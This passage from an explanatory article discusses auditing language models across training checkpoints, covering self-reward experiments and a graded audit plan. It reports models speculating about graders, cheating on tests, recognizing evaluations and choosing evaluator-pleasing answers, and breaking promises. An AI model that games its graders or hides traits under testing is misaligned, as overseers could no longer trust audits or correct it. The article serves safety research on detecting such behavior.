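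This is encouraging for claims about later checkpoints, but it concerns reasoning scores, and a small remainder that hardly affects those scores could still matter for honesty. Steady movement inside the model can also produce a sudden change in behavior. In the table above, the trait's log-odds increase by the same amount at every update, yet the share of answers showing the trait rises from 15 to 96 percent within 100 updates.

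### The same starting model, different outcomes

Runs that begin with identical weights can also diverge during reinforcement learning. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, and that score was the reward.

The model's behavior after training differed widely between runs. In one run, its outputs included claims of humanlike feelings; in another, they read like the words of a party loyalist; and in a third, they were strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model's outputs always identified it correctly, but after some runs they identified it as a different model or even a guardian angel.

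The setup probably exaggerates how much ordinary runs differ. A model that scores itself can reinforce almost anything it says, whereas a grader that checks for correct answers pushes all the runs in a common direction. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and 30 of the runs used a differently worded request for the score. Still, the work shows that auditing the starting weights and having a full list of the training prompts may not be enough to predict the result.

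### Which checkpoints developers and outsiders examine

Some developers already look at more than the final weights. Anthropic releases each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Højmark and colleagues summarize the findings on grader-related behavior in several 2026 cards.

| Model | What Anthropic examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Snapshots from early in training | The model speculated about what a grader might check and adjusted its answers |
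| Claude Opus 4.8 | Activations during reinforcement learning | In about 5% of sampled episodes, signs of grader awareness that the model did not express |
| Claude Fable 5 | Internal representations over the course of training | A growing distinction between tasks that are easy and hard to cheat on |

The early snapshots of Opus 4.8 were not the released weights, so they alone can't show what users received. Anthropic followed a representation in Fable 5 as training progressed, which comes closer to the comparison needed to support claims about timing. Anthropic also tested whether the model used what the probes found. Pushing the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

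Most audits test a model at only one stage. The automated systems that Rosu and Wang describe question a candidate model before release. METR, an outside evaluator, also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with that setup. This is strong evidence that the model cheats, but a single evaluation can't show when in training the tendency arose.

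Outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to study earlier stages of a closed model. Højmark and several colleagues at Apollo Research obtained the o3 results in a joint project with OpenAI, and Apollo has since announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations there. Without such an arrangement, researchers depend on developers who publish checkpoints, such as those of Olmo and Pythia. As a result, outsiders often know least about the training history of the most widely used models.

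### Whether safety work needs the training history

Biderman and colleagues argue that knowing why a model gave a certain answer is useful to a company that has to account for its product, but that a scientific explanation also has to cover how and why the model developed that behavior in training. An account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces, not just to one set of weights.

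Their strongest practical argument is that fixing finished models has worked poorly. Safety training can fail when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data, phrases a request in the past tense or asks in a less common language. When the image generator DALL-E 2 showed mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model itself remained biased.

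Training history can also help with prediction. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which text a model would eventually memorize. A developer who can predict a problem could change the data before it develops. The study's predictions were not yet good enough to identify the specific passages a large model would memorize.

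The opposing view, which Biderman and colleagues call safety pragmatism, prioritizes reducing harm now. Companies are already deploying models, and waiting for a theory of training would leave users unprotected. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in the field, including a similar one called pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by how well they help with specific safety tasks.

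The pragmatic case is strongest when a detector finds something. A developer who learns that a model breaks its promises in 87 percent of attempts has reason to hold back the release, whatever caused the behavior. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in the late checkpoint without needing an earlier one. If the developer had waited for a good explanation of how the gap arose, it would have acted too late.

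Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term safeguards are often necessary, but argue that failures keep recurring because developers patch symptoms. They say a science of training would supplement those safeguards. A pragmatist could answer that a model's training history is expensive to study and that its lessons may not carry over to the next model, as the failed replication on Olmo suggests.

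The two sides are often making different claims. Detecting a problem is enough to show that a released model has it, but predicting how later checkpoints or new runs will behave requires evidence from training. The two sides actually disagree about what to do after finding a problem, when a developer can train against the behavior and test again.

Højmark and colleagues give a reason to distrust a good result on that second test. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval can learn to avoid a behavior in the settings where graders disapprove of it, without changing otherwise. Some models also identified the researchers' questions as tests and chose the answer they predicted an evaluator would prefer. In such cases, a detector that finds nothing in the repaired model is weak evidence that the repair worked. A developer who knew what produced the behavior could remove the cause and check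 that it does not return.

An early checkpoint may be less able to recognize tests, which could make its answers more candid, but it may also lack the trait auditors are looking for. Before relying on early checkpoints in audits, researchers would have to plant a known trait at different stages of training and compare how often auditors find it.

### A graded audit

An auditor doesn't need every kind of evidence for every claim. The table lists five kinds and roughly how much computing each takes for a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens. The estimates use the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token and running a model takes about two. They leave out staff time, which could easily be the largest cost of the steps that need less computing.

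| Step | Example | Cost as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the released weights | One SAE fitted on 500 million tokens | 0.002% |
| Repeat on neighboring checkpoints | Four more checkpoints | 0.007% |
| Repeat the tool with new seeds | Four more SAEs on the same activations | 0.0005% |
| Fork late training | Ten copies of the last 1% of training | 10% |
| Retrain small models | 20 runs with 1% of the weights and 10% of the tokens | 2% |

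The auditor should confirm that the weights being audited are exactly the ones users will receive. If the search finds the trait it is looking for, an intervention can show whether the trait affects the model's behavior. If the search finds nothing, the auditor should plant the trait in copies of the model and measure how often the same method finds it. Fine-tuning 20 copies on 10 million tokens each would add another 0.002 percent to the compute, not counting the searches. Planted traits may be easier to find than ones that arose naturally, so the measured sensitivity is probably an upper limit.

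Repeating the audit on neighboring checkpoints is most informative around a change in training, such as the start of reinforcement learning. If X was clear at an earlier checkpoint and is missing from the released one, the auditor should fit a new probe before concluding that the model lost it. If X is weak but growing, further training could make it important, although the released model won't change.

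**Rerunning the tool with new seeds** gives the auditor the baseline needed before interpreting any difference between checkpoints. This step takes the fewest resources of any in the table. In a behavioral audit, the equivalent is repeating the conversations and varying the wording of the prompts.

Training ten copies of the model from the same late checkpoint, each with a different data order or, in reinforcement learning, different sampled answers, shows how much the remaining training can still change the model. This is expensive, and usually only the developer can do it. It makes sense when the developer plans to train again from that checkpoint, for example to produce an updated version. The result doesn't apply to training runs that start from scratch.

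**Retraining small models** is a practical way to get independent runs, which are the only direct test of a claim about the whole recipe. But results can depend on model size. Trott found that in larger Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token appeared earlier, developed faster and became more selective than in smaller ones. A small model without X is therefore weak evidence that a large one will lack it. If X appears in small runs with some seeds but not others, the developer has good reason to check more than one large run before saying that the recipe produces it.
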